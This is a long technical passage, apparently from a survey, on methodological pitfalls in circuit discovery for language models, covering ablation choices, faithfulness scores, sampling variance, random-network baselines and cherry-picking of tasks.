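Some replacements put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would cause, and its behavior in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda found an example in head 0.10 of GPT-2 small. On normal IOI prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first, which helps the model. The patching scores marked the head as harmful when they added random noise to the second name, but not when they swapped names instead. The noise had largely removed the head's usual attention pattern, so the negative score probably reflects that disruption rather than the head's normal role. They call this evidence tentative.

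The two corruptions also revealed different parts of the IOI circuit. With probability as the measure, noise missed the one name mover that swapping names had detected, and it found only two of the four heads that steer attention away from "John", while swapping found three. But noise found one of the two heads that detect the repeated name, which swapping had missed. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

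Misleading results can also look like successes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is often harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later components. But suppose a neuron fires only when its input exceeds 5, and the input stays below 3 on every real prompt. A patch that raises the input to 8 switches the neuron on. If the neuron happens to make the expected answer more likely, the analyst will credit the patched component with a mechanism that the model never uses.

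Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. One of the interventions was distributed alignment search, which learns which direction in an activation to swap. Liu and Chen trained it with the pathways in place, on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she". When the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the method's successes came mainly through the pathways. Two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance on this task at identifying the misleading successes.

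That shows what an optimised intervention can do when a hidden route exists, but real models may have few such routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one task, but the search was deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. Liu and Chen treat these cases as candidate hidden routes. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination of activations is unnatural, so 0.8% may be too low.

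Unnatural combinations of activations are a particular problem for circuit discovery. In resample ablation, each replacement activation comes from a real prompt, but a faithfulness test replaces thousands of activations and keeps the rest, so some components carry information about Mary and John while others carry information about Anna and Tom. Li and Janson count this as spoofing, and it may explain why resample ablation does more damage than mean ablation in their results.

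### Retesting three published circuits

In July 2024 Miller and colleagues listed six such choices and measured how much published faithfulness scores depended on them. The choices were how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

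Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Ablating a path isolates a single chain of components from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left paths out of their experiments.

The last two choices on their list give four tests. An analyst can ablate the complement in a clean run and check whether the behaviour persists, or restore the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run and check whether the behaviour returns. Both tests measure how closely the output matches the full model's, but restoring nodes also lets the clean signal travel along edges outside the circuit. The analyst can also ablate the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour, or restore only the complement, which should not bring it back.

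Heimersheim and Nanda stress that ablating and restoring individual components test different things. Ablating shows which components are necessary, and restoring shows which are sufficient. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, ablating only one changes nothing, so both heads score zero. Restoring only one brings the answer back, so both get the maximum score.

The IOI circuit was the main test. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% by ablating nodes outside the circuit, at the token positions it specified, with means taken over about seven corrupted prompts per sentence template. Changing one thing at a time moved the score in both directions:

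| Change to the procedure | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of mean | Lower; significant for nodes, not for edges |
| All token positions instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| More corrupted prompts in the mean | Steadily higher |
| Only prompts where the repeated name comes first, or only those where it comes second | Higher when it comes first |

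The combination of edges and specific positions matters most because Wang and colleagues described their circuit that way. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues argue that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

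The second circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, in a four-layer model without MLPs. Its discoverers specified edges and token positions but tested the circuit with resample ablation of whole nodes at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, mean ablation gave a much better score than resample ablation. Scores were also much lower when they treated token positions separately, which suggested that the circuit performs important computation at positions its discoverers had not listed.

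The third was a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample-ablating it gave 0%, and the circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablated components pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues say this doesn't refute the original study, because its aim was to find where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit.

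Miller and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. Their retests of the three published circuits directly support the first conclusion. The evidence for the second comes from the compiled models, because they changed only the test for the published circuits and did not repeat the discovery.

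Bayat Makou and colleagues later extended the result, using resample ablation to find circuits in five Pythia models. On a copying task, the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 0.42 to 0.96 across the models under resample ablation, but from 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation. On a task where the model has to choose "is" or "are", the circuits kept about 90% of the model's accuracy under resample ablation but scored between 0.33 and 0.51 under zero ablation, no better than guessing. These circuits depended on constant information from the components outside them, which resample ablation supplied.

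Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeated circuit discovery for IOI in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings. The combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a log scale), and the type of ablation alone for another 4.4%. The 78.8% includes any effect of corrupted prompts alone, because the breakdown doesn't list that separately. Mahale also summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and the layers it mostly used. Two analyses disagreed on this statement 73.2% of the time, and holding the type of ablation fixed reduced that only to 70.1%. Standardizing the type of ablation might therefore do little to make conclusions agree, although this result covers only one model and one task.

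### When the test keeps edges the method rejected

Discovery algorithms often select edges, but most studies then test the circuit at the level of components, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who call this source-level evaluation. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges the algorithm rejected. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

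Source-level evaluation can keep far more edges than the circuit contains. By Mahale's count, GPT-2 small has 157 sources for its 32,491 edges, or about 207 outgoing edges per source. If a circuit's 200 edges come from 60 sources with this average number of outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps about 12,400 edges. The paper would report a circuit with 0.6% of the model's edges, but the score would be measured with 38% of them kept.

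Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the copying task. They extracted circuits under five conditions that varied how common the words in the prompts were, then took the edges that appeared in all five circuits. These shared edges had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The source level inflated accuracy more in larger models, from 0.22 in the smallest to 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b.

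The 0.85 applies to this core, which is deliberately incomplete. Scores for complete circuits can be inflated less. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4b already averaged 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 0.12. But at source level the core and the full circuit score nearly the same, so an analyst who had found only the core would have seen a score near 1 and had no reason to look for the missing edges.

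Miller and colleagues found the opposite for IOI, where testing edges gave higher scores than testing nodes. The different output measures may explain this. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and extra edges mostly helped the copying circuits reach that limit. The logit difference has no such limit, and some of the extra edges in the IOI test may feed heads that work against the right answer, so cutting them would raise the score. Neither study tested this explanation. Source-level evaluation is more permissive in that it keeps more of the network, but its effect on the score depends on what the extra edges do.

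Token positions raise a similar problem. The version of ACDC that Bayat Makou and colleagues used makes one decision per edge, so it keeps an edge at every position even if the model needs it at only one. They list this as a limitation, since two circuits that use the same edge at different positions would look interchangeable.

### When disagreement is not an error

As with output measures, two analysts who get different scores from different ablations may both be right, because they asked different questions. Miller and colleagues take roughly this view and say that no method is clearly correct for most of these choices.

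Li and Janson argue that studies of component importance all seek to measure the best performance the model could have achieved without the component, and that only optimal ablation measures it. This is a good argument against using zero ablation to measure lost information, but it does not settle which information belongs to the task. The optimal value is a constant fitted to IOI prompts, so it can preserve whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that the answer is a name. An analyst who wants to find the components responsible for that information still needs a different replacement or a wider set of prompts.

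The defence works only if readers can tell which question a paper addressed. The paper has to report the replacement value, the prompts that supplied it, and the number of prompts in any average. It also has to describe the corruption and the information left in place, and state whether the test ablated nodes or edges, at which positions, and whether it removed the complement or restored the circuit. The claim has to include the same conditions. For IOI, a fair version of "this circuit performs 87% of the task" would be "these 26 heads reach 87% of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name when all MLPs are intact and the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages from prompts about three unrelated people."

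Some disagreements come from errors that full disclosure does not fix. An average over seven prompts and an average over a hundred estimate the same quantity, so if the score keeps rising as the analyst adds prompts, the smaller sample was inadequate. If a paper claims that a circuit consists of a particular set of edges, a test that keeps other edges does not test that claim. Miller and colleagues, who otherwise tolerate different choices, say that circuits specified as edges need edge ablation and circuits specified by position need position-specific ablation. When noise breaks a head, as it seems to have done to head 0.10, the resulting score is poor evidence of what the head does on ordinary prompts.

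## Sampling noise and comparison with chance

An analyst can keep the output measure, the cut-off and the ablation fixed and still get a different circuit from a different batch of prompts. Each edge's score is an average over the sampled prompts, so it has sampling error, which can move the score across the cut-off and add the edge to the circuit or remove it.

Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.03 and 1.00, and the circuit has room for only one of them. Each edge's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is 0.5/√100, or 0.05. If the two errors are independent, the weaker edge gets the higher average, and is included in the circuit instead of the stronger one, about 34% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this almost never happens.

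### How much the scores vary

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. They patched each edge on individual prompts to get exact scores, and compared these with EAP's estimates. The exact scores had a standard deviation close to half their mean. The EAP estimates often had a standard deviation larger than their mean.

The exact scores vary because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. This variation isn't measurement error, since patching the same edge on the same pair of prompts always gives the same number. EAP adds approximation error, but its estimates generally have both a smaller standard deviation and a smaller mean than the exact scores. Their relative spread is larger because the mean shrinks by more than the standard deviation does.

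Méloux and colleagues conclude that a signal-to-noise ratio this low makes it risky to identify a stable circuit from a finite sample. But the ratio is for a single prompt, and averaging over 100 prompts divides the spread by ten. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the analyst then knows its average to within about 10%. That is enough to tell an important edge from an inert one, but not to rank edges with similar scores. Instability should therefore come mostly from edges near the cut-off, and increase with the number of such edges.

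### Rerunning discovery on resampled prompts

To see the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new data by resampling existing data. They made 100 resampled sets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They then ran EAP-IG on each set and computed the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits. They also repeated discovery on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts.

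Mean overlap was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their edges at an overlap of 0.561, and about 88% at 0.79. The table breaks down these averages. SVA is subject-verb agreement, a task in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. Error is again the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

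| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small, SVA | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SVA | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run | 0.80 | 0.77 |
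| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SVA | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The bootstrap gave the least stable circuits, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts. But a newly generated dataset is also a finite sample, so its circuits should vary at least as much as those from a resampled one, unless the datasets differ in some other way, such as size. They do seem to differ, because Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and only 15% with new datasets, a gap too large for resampling to explain. The 0.561 is therefore a poor guide to how much circuits vary in general.

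The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on SVA is also uninformative, because the circuit had only one edge with these settings. The most useful row is probably GPT-2 small on IOI, where the circuits mostly worked. In the comparison of estimator settings, the same method and settings produced a 20-edge circuit for this task. Two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges have an overlap of 0.67, so in a typical pair each circuit had about four edges that the other lacked. A claim about the circuit's broad shape could still hold despite this variation, but a claim about a particular edge might not.

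Some edges recur even when both the data and the settings vary. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at all. About half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80%. Reporting these frequencies would show readers which parts of the circuit to trust.

### Three sources of variation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance that earlier work had called instability. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit between batches of the same kind of prompt. Rephrasing variance is the change when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt. They conclude that a better estimator can reduce resampling variance, that rephrasing variance reflects something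 real about the model, and that sample-wise variance is mostly harmless.

Their estimator is conductance-based EAP (CEAP). It changes how EAP-IG combines gradients along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one:

EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in activation during the step × gradient at that step)

EAP-IG and CEAP agree if the activation changes by the same amount at every step, which it usually doesn't. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 2 in the first half of the path and from 2 to 3 in the second. The output rises by 1 per unit of activation below 2 and by 3 per unit above it. The true effect is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3, or 5, and CEAP gives 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation, 3, by the average gradient, 2, and gives 6. If a second edge has a true effect of 5.5 and a constant gradient, EAP-IG scores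 it correctly but ranks it below the first edge, although patching it would change the output more.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks such edges correctly and that EAP-IG's score doesn't. The proof covers functions that are sums of separate branches. In a transformer, later components respond to earlier ones, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. It also doesn't establish whether the ranking stays the same from batch to batch.

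The CEAP paper tested stability experimentally, comparing circuits from four subsamples of 1,000 prompts for each template in three tasks, using two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. It reports that the overlaps between CEAP's circuits were "higher than, or at least on par with" EAP-IG's, and that the circuits were about as faithful. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that CEAP can "substantially lessen" resampling variance. CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, so there is little reason not to try it, but analysts should still measure the remaining variation.

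More data would not remove the variance caused by rephrasing prompts. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit separately on each of 1,000 SVA prompts in GPT-2 small, at a circuit size where average faithfulness was within 0.2 of perfect. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The researchers also found template-dependent circuits on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

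They cite an early version of Méloux and colleagues' study for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but in the 2026 version paraphrases gave the highest average overlap. The two findings may be compatible, because a circuit averaged over a mixture of wordings can stay much the same from one mixture to the next even if the model doesn't use all of it for any single wording.

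Wu and colleagues conclude from this that researchers may never find a circuit that covers every phrasing of a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding such a circuit "impossible", while the preprint's abstract says only that it "may be challenging". The preprint's wording fits the evidence better, because a few templates in two small models can't show what would happen across all templates or in larger models. Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore come from components that do several unrelated jobs.

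Sample-wise variance can look alarming. On one SVA prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, where 0 is perfect, while some larger circuits reached about 80. Wu and colleagues trace such values to dividing by the full model's effect, which also gave Miller and colleagues ratios in the tens of thousands of percent. If the clean prompt raises the full model's score by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the unfaithfulness is 4, although the gap between them is only 0.04. If it raises them by 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is 0.2, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.25.

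They add that prompts with a weak effect are harder to cover with a small circuit. As the effect grows, the most important edges contribute much more and the minor ones only slightly more, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total on a weak prompt. They call the variance "largely benign", which is a little generous, because the extreme values do come from the metric but the circuit also leaves out more of what the model does on those prompts.

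### A guarantee against small edits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to build stability into circuit discovery with a procedure that works with any discovery method. It deletes each prompt at random with a fixed probability, runs discovery on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps an edge if more than a set share of the runs, such as 90%, include it in the circuit, and rejects the edge if more than that share leave it out. Otherwise it abstains, and the edge is left out of the final circuit. Each decision must also pass a statistical test, because 1,000 runs only estimate the true share.

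In return, they guarantee with 99.9% confidence that each decision would survive any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. With a required share τ and a deletion probability p,

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

An edited prompt can affect only the runs in which it survives deletion. With r replaced prompts, the share of runs that include at least one of them is 1 − pʳ, so an edge's vote can fall by at most that much. The formula gives the largest r for which a vote above τ must stay above one half. For IOI, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, which gives r = 9. Nine edits could cut an edge's vote from 90% to about 53%, which is still a majority but is below τ, so a rerun of the whole procedure might abstain on that edge. Their theorem's wording implies that the rerun would give the same decision, but the proof establishes this only for the majority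 vote.

The guarantee assumes that prompts are deleted independently and that the discovery method ignores their order. It does not require the method to be correct, so a method that always picks the same wrong edges would be certified. Nine edits is also a much smaller change than drawing a new sample, which would replace all 100 prompts used to find the IOI circuit.

Certifying a circuit against more edits requires deleting more prompts in each run. For Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues certified the circuit against 50 edits by deleting each of the 100 prompts with 99% probability, so runs used one prompt on average. About 37% of such draws contain no prompts, and the published sampling procedure has no step for an empty draw. An edge can therefore appear in 90% of runs only if discovery returns it from some empty draws or the code redraws, and the proof doesn't allow for redrawing.

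The certified circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's. On GPT-2 small, both reached 100% accuracy on held-out prompts from the original tasks, but the certified circuits used 12.9% of the model's edges for IOI, compared with 30% for EAP-IG's, and 1% for Greater-Than, compared with 4%. Some of this advantage may come from selection, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and p for each task and reported the most accurate one, choosing the smaller circuit to break ties.

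A thousand separate runs would take a thousand times as long as one, but reusing each example's forward and backward passes cut this to about 2.4 times in a test on an image classifier. A less obvious drawback of abstention is that it can exclude an edge the model uses on only one of several templates, because the edge loses too many votes to enter the circuit.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

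A circuit can be perfectly stable and still be no better than an arbitrary set of edges. Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for this and applied them to six circuits, two of them from Tracr models, where the correct circuit is known. Three of their tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence tests whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour. The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
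- Independence tests whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. Once the analyst removes the circuit, the rest of the model's scores should carry no information about the full model's scores.
- Minimality tests for unnecessary edges. For each edge, they compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a random edge that they had added to the circuit themselves. They correct for the number of edges tested.

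| Circuit | What the model does | Result on the three strict tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Outputs the share of characters that are "x" | Matches the ideal |
| Tracr, reverse | Reverses a sequence | Matches the ideal |
| Induction | Continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text | Passes independence and minimality |
| Docstring | Predicts the next argument name in a function's documentation | Passes minimality |
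| IOI | Completes the sentence with "Mary" | Passes none |
| Greater-Than | Completes the end year of a war | Passes none |

A circuit passes each of these tests unless there is enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that it is ideal, so passing is easier with less data. With 20 prompts, a circuit that outscores the model 70% of the time would pass the equivalence test about nine times out of ten. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. Failures are therefore more informative than passes. Since no real circuit is likely to be exactly ideal, most would probably fail with a large enough sample.

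Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. For each comparison, they built 100 random circuits, joining random paths from the input to the output until each circuit reached a chosen size. To pass, the real circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90% of the random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The Docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

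These results rule out that the published circuits are arbitrary subnetworks. They don't show that the circuits contain the right edges, because a random circuit is a weak baseline. A random circuit that leaves out a tenth of the edges will probably break some important pathway, so a circuit doesn't have to be very accurate to outperform it. A harder comparison would be with versions of the published circuit in which some edges are swapped for others with nearly the same importance scores.

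Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random one of the same size. It did for all four non-Tracr circuits when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but not always when they came from the whole model. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing every activation in the model with its corrupted version did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. One possible reason is spoofing, because only the partly corrupted model mixes activations from different prompts. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

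In the minimality tests, about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit could be removed, starting with the least important edges, with little effect on faithfulness. Later work used both circuits as reference answers for scoring discovery algorithms, so an algorithm would have scored lower for leaving out the unnecessary edges.

### Random networks and the dead salmon

Comparing a circuit with a random circuit from a trained model tests whether the chosen edges are special. Testing whether the method would also find a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing requires a comparison with an untrained network, whose weights are still random.

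Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard make this argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. Analyzing a scan involves a very large number of separate tests, and some will look significant by chance unless the analyst corrects for their number. Likewise, if an analyst tested all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small at the 5% level and none had any effect, about 1,600 would still look significant.

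According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several kinds of interpretability method can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. These include feature attribution, which scores parts of the input by their influence on the output; probing, which trains a small classifier to read information from activations; sparse autoencoders, which break activations into candidate features; and even some causal analyses.

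A circuit discovery method that keeps the 200 highest-scoring edges will return a circuit from any network, even an untrained one. Patching in an untrained network also produces real causal effects, because changing an activation still changes the output. Describing those effects as a mechanism for choosing the right name would be a mistake.

Circuit studies usually begin by confirming that the model can do the task, a safeguard the salmon study lacked. An untrained network would choose between Mary and John at about chance, and an analyst would stop there. This check doesn't show how much of a trained model's circuit reflects training and how much comes from the architecture or the method. The analyst could find out by running the same pipeline on untrained copies of the model. If the resulting circuits had similar layers and a similar faithfulness score, those features would be poor evidence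 of a learned mechanism.

Correcting for multiple comparisons was a simple fix for the salmon study's error. Méloux and his co-authors argue that interpretability has a deeper problem, because for many common questions the record of a network's computation doesn't determine a unique explanation. Correcting for the number of edges makes an analyst less likely to accept an edge with no effect, but it doesn't help her choose between two circuits that fit the data equally well and whose edges all have real effects. Méloux and his co-authors want researchers to treat explanations as statistical and causal claims, which would mean stating the alternatives and the uncertainty.

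### Many draws from one set of settings

Unreported noise also lets analysts select favorable results. In Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap for GPT-2 small on IOI, circuit error averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of about 0.027. If an analyst ran the same pipeline on ten batches of prompts and reported only the lowest error, she could expect it to be about 0.07, assuming the errors are normally distributed. With 20 batches, it would be about 0.06. Her methods section would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from the settings that she had picked the best batch.

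She can do this without intending to. She might rerun discovery after fixing a bug, then after adding prompts, then after changing the random seed, and stop once the circuit makes sense. Each rerun has a good reason, but the decision to stop depends on the result. Simmons and colleagues simulated a similar practice, in which a researcher looks at the data before deciding whether to collect more.

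The list of edges gives an analyst even more room to cherry-pick than the score does. Suppose an edge would complete a neat explanation of how the model finds the repeated name, and that it appears in the circuit in 30% of batches. Over five batches, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An analyst who expects to see that edge will probably treat the batch that contains it as the one that worked.

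Scoring the chosen circuit on a large set of fresh prompts would remove the bias in the error, but it would not show whether the edge tends to appear in other batches, because a circuit can score just as well with an edge that most batches would have left out. To judge the edge, readers need to know how often it appeared across all the batches, including those the analyst abandoned.

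## Choosing the model, the task and the examples

An analyst who reports the best of several batches of prompts has selected a result. She has more room for selection earlier in the study, when she chooses the model, the behaviour to explain and the examples to publish. She has to make these choices because nobody can study every task in every model, but readers can allow for them only if she reports how she made them.

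### What counts as cherry-picking

A researcher cherry-picks when she presents favourable examples, tasks, models or settings without saying how she chose them. *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* defines cherry-picking more narrowly, as leaving out variables, relationships or conditions that did not reach statistical significance. It distinguishes this from p-hacking, which is adjusting the data or the analysis according to the significance of the result, and from HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), which is presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction. A circuit researcher who tries six tasks and reports only the one with a clean circuit is cherry-picking. If she adjusts the cut-off on that task until the circuit looks good, that is closer to p-hacking.

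Several legitimate practices also involve selection, but they differ in what the researcher tells her readers.

| Practice | What the researcher reports | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | The favourable cases only | Readers cannot tell |
| Declared case study | That the examples are successes, and preferably how many attempts failed | The mechanism exists in these cases |
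| Convenient test bed | Why the task suits the test, such as low cost or a known answer | One method beats another on this task |
| Exploratory search | How widely she looked, and that she had made no prediction | A hypothesis to test on new data |

Readers can rarely prove cherry-picking from a finished paper. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of benchmark datasets, lists papers that used only part of the archive, such as 48 of 85 problems, without explaining why. The reason may have been innocent, but an outsider cannot know. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations that describe how an input would have to change to alter a model's decision. Cherry-picked explanations can look just like ordinary variation, and reproducing the stated procedure doesn't rule out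 discarded alternatives. Circuits have the same problem, because released code for an IOI circuit gives the same output whether the researchers tried one task or thirty.

### Casper's criticism

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Stephen Casper complained that much of the field's progress came from "streetlight interpretability", meaning work on problems that are easy to study, often with cherry-picked models and tasks. He had argued earlier that year that when prominent papers on image networks showed synthetic pictures that strongly activated a neuron, the pictures were much easier to interpret than those for typical neurons. In other papers, he argued, researchers picked a few circuits from the vast number possible in a network, without correcting for how many they could have examined.

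He objected that papers seldom explained their choice of tasks, so researchers might in effect have p-hacked some of the results. The tasks were also simple enough for a person to guess the mechanism in advance, which would not be true of the failures that safety researchers most want to find. He still thought most of the papers made a fairly compelling case for their mechanisms, and he praised Wang and colleagues' ablation tests.

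Some readers defended the pictures, arguing that synthetic images can reveal what a neuron responds to when real examples are ambiguous. Casper agreed that they were a useful supplement but still wanted tests based on practical tasks. Another reader defended toy problems because they need few resources, let more people take part, and isolate one difficulty at a time. Researchers can discard any solution that fails to scale. This is a good defence of using toy problems to develop methods, but it gives no reason to expect those methods to work as well on harder problems.

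Casper also tried to test the criticism by training two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenging others to recover the rules, so the solvers could not choose a convenient task. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge, in which a network labelled handwritten digits by their distance from a particular image. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. In the second, a one-layer transformer sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not recover the rule. They argued that recovering it was infeasible because the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from its neighbours.

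Two toy networks are too few to establish a success rate, and Casper reports that several other people got stuck. The result from the second network is still useful evidence about selection. A researcher looking for a tidy algorithm might have dropped that network and tried another. If researchers routinely did this, tidy algorithms would look more common in the literature than they are.

### Why the same few tasks return

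*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement (SVA) and a task on gendered pronouns because small models can do these tasks and earlier studies provide clues about the mechanism. The tasks also suit the method because their prompts, unlike most requests to a chatbot, have close counterparts with different correct answers. For example, replacing "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" changes the correct verb from "are" to "is" and leaves the rest of the prompt the same, which gives the analyst a corrupted prompt and two answers to compare.

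Most studies use small models, mainly to save compute. Exact patching is slow even in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, which is much faster, but still left the two largest Pythia models (6.9 and 12 billion parameters) out of their circuit search.

We know much more about how fragile circuit results are because research groups have studied the same tasks and models. Miller and colleagues could measure the effect of changing the ablation because a published IOI circuit and score already existed, and Shi and colleagues could run their tests on the same circuit. Small models also let researchers check fast estimates against exact patching.

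The argument against using tasks with a one-word contrast and a short, known answer is that they are also the most likely to yield a small circuit that people can describe, so success on them may overstate how well the method works elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues also warn that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", in which methods improve only on those tasks. For their benchmark they chose two well-studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, and two that circuit researchers had not studied, multiple-choice questions and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observes that most work fits its interpretation to one task and model, which makes the results hard to generalise.

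Papers rarely report the tasks that researchers tried and dropped, so this argument is hard to test directly. It is easier to check whether a published circuit still works on prompts or models that its discoverers did not choose.

### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts that its supposed algorithm could not solve. That algorithm relies on only one name being repeated. The DoubleIO prompts include an extra sentence, "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice. The TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times and John's twice. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" on DoubleIO, with about 89% confidence.

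They generated 200 prompts of each kind and compared average logit differences:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit ÷ model | Extended circuit | Extended circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

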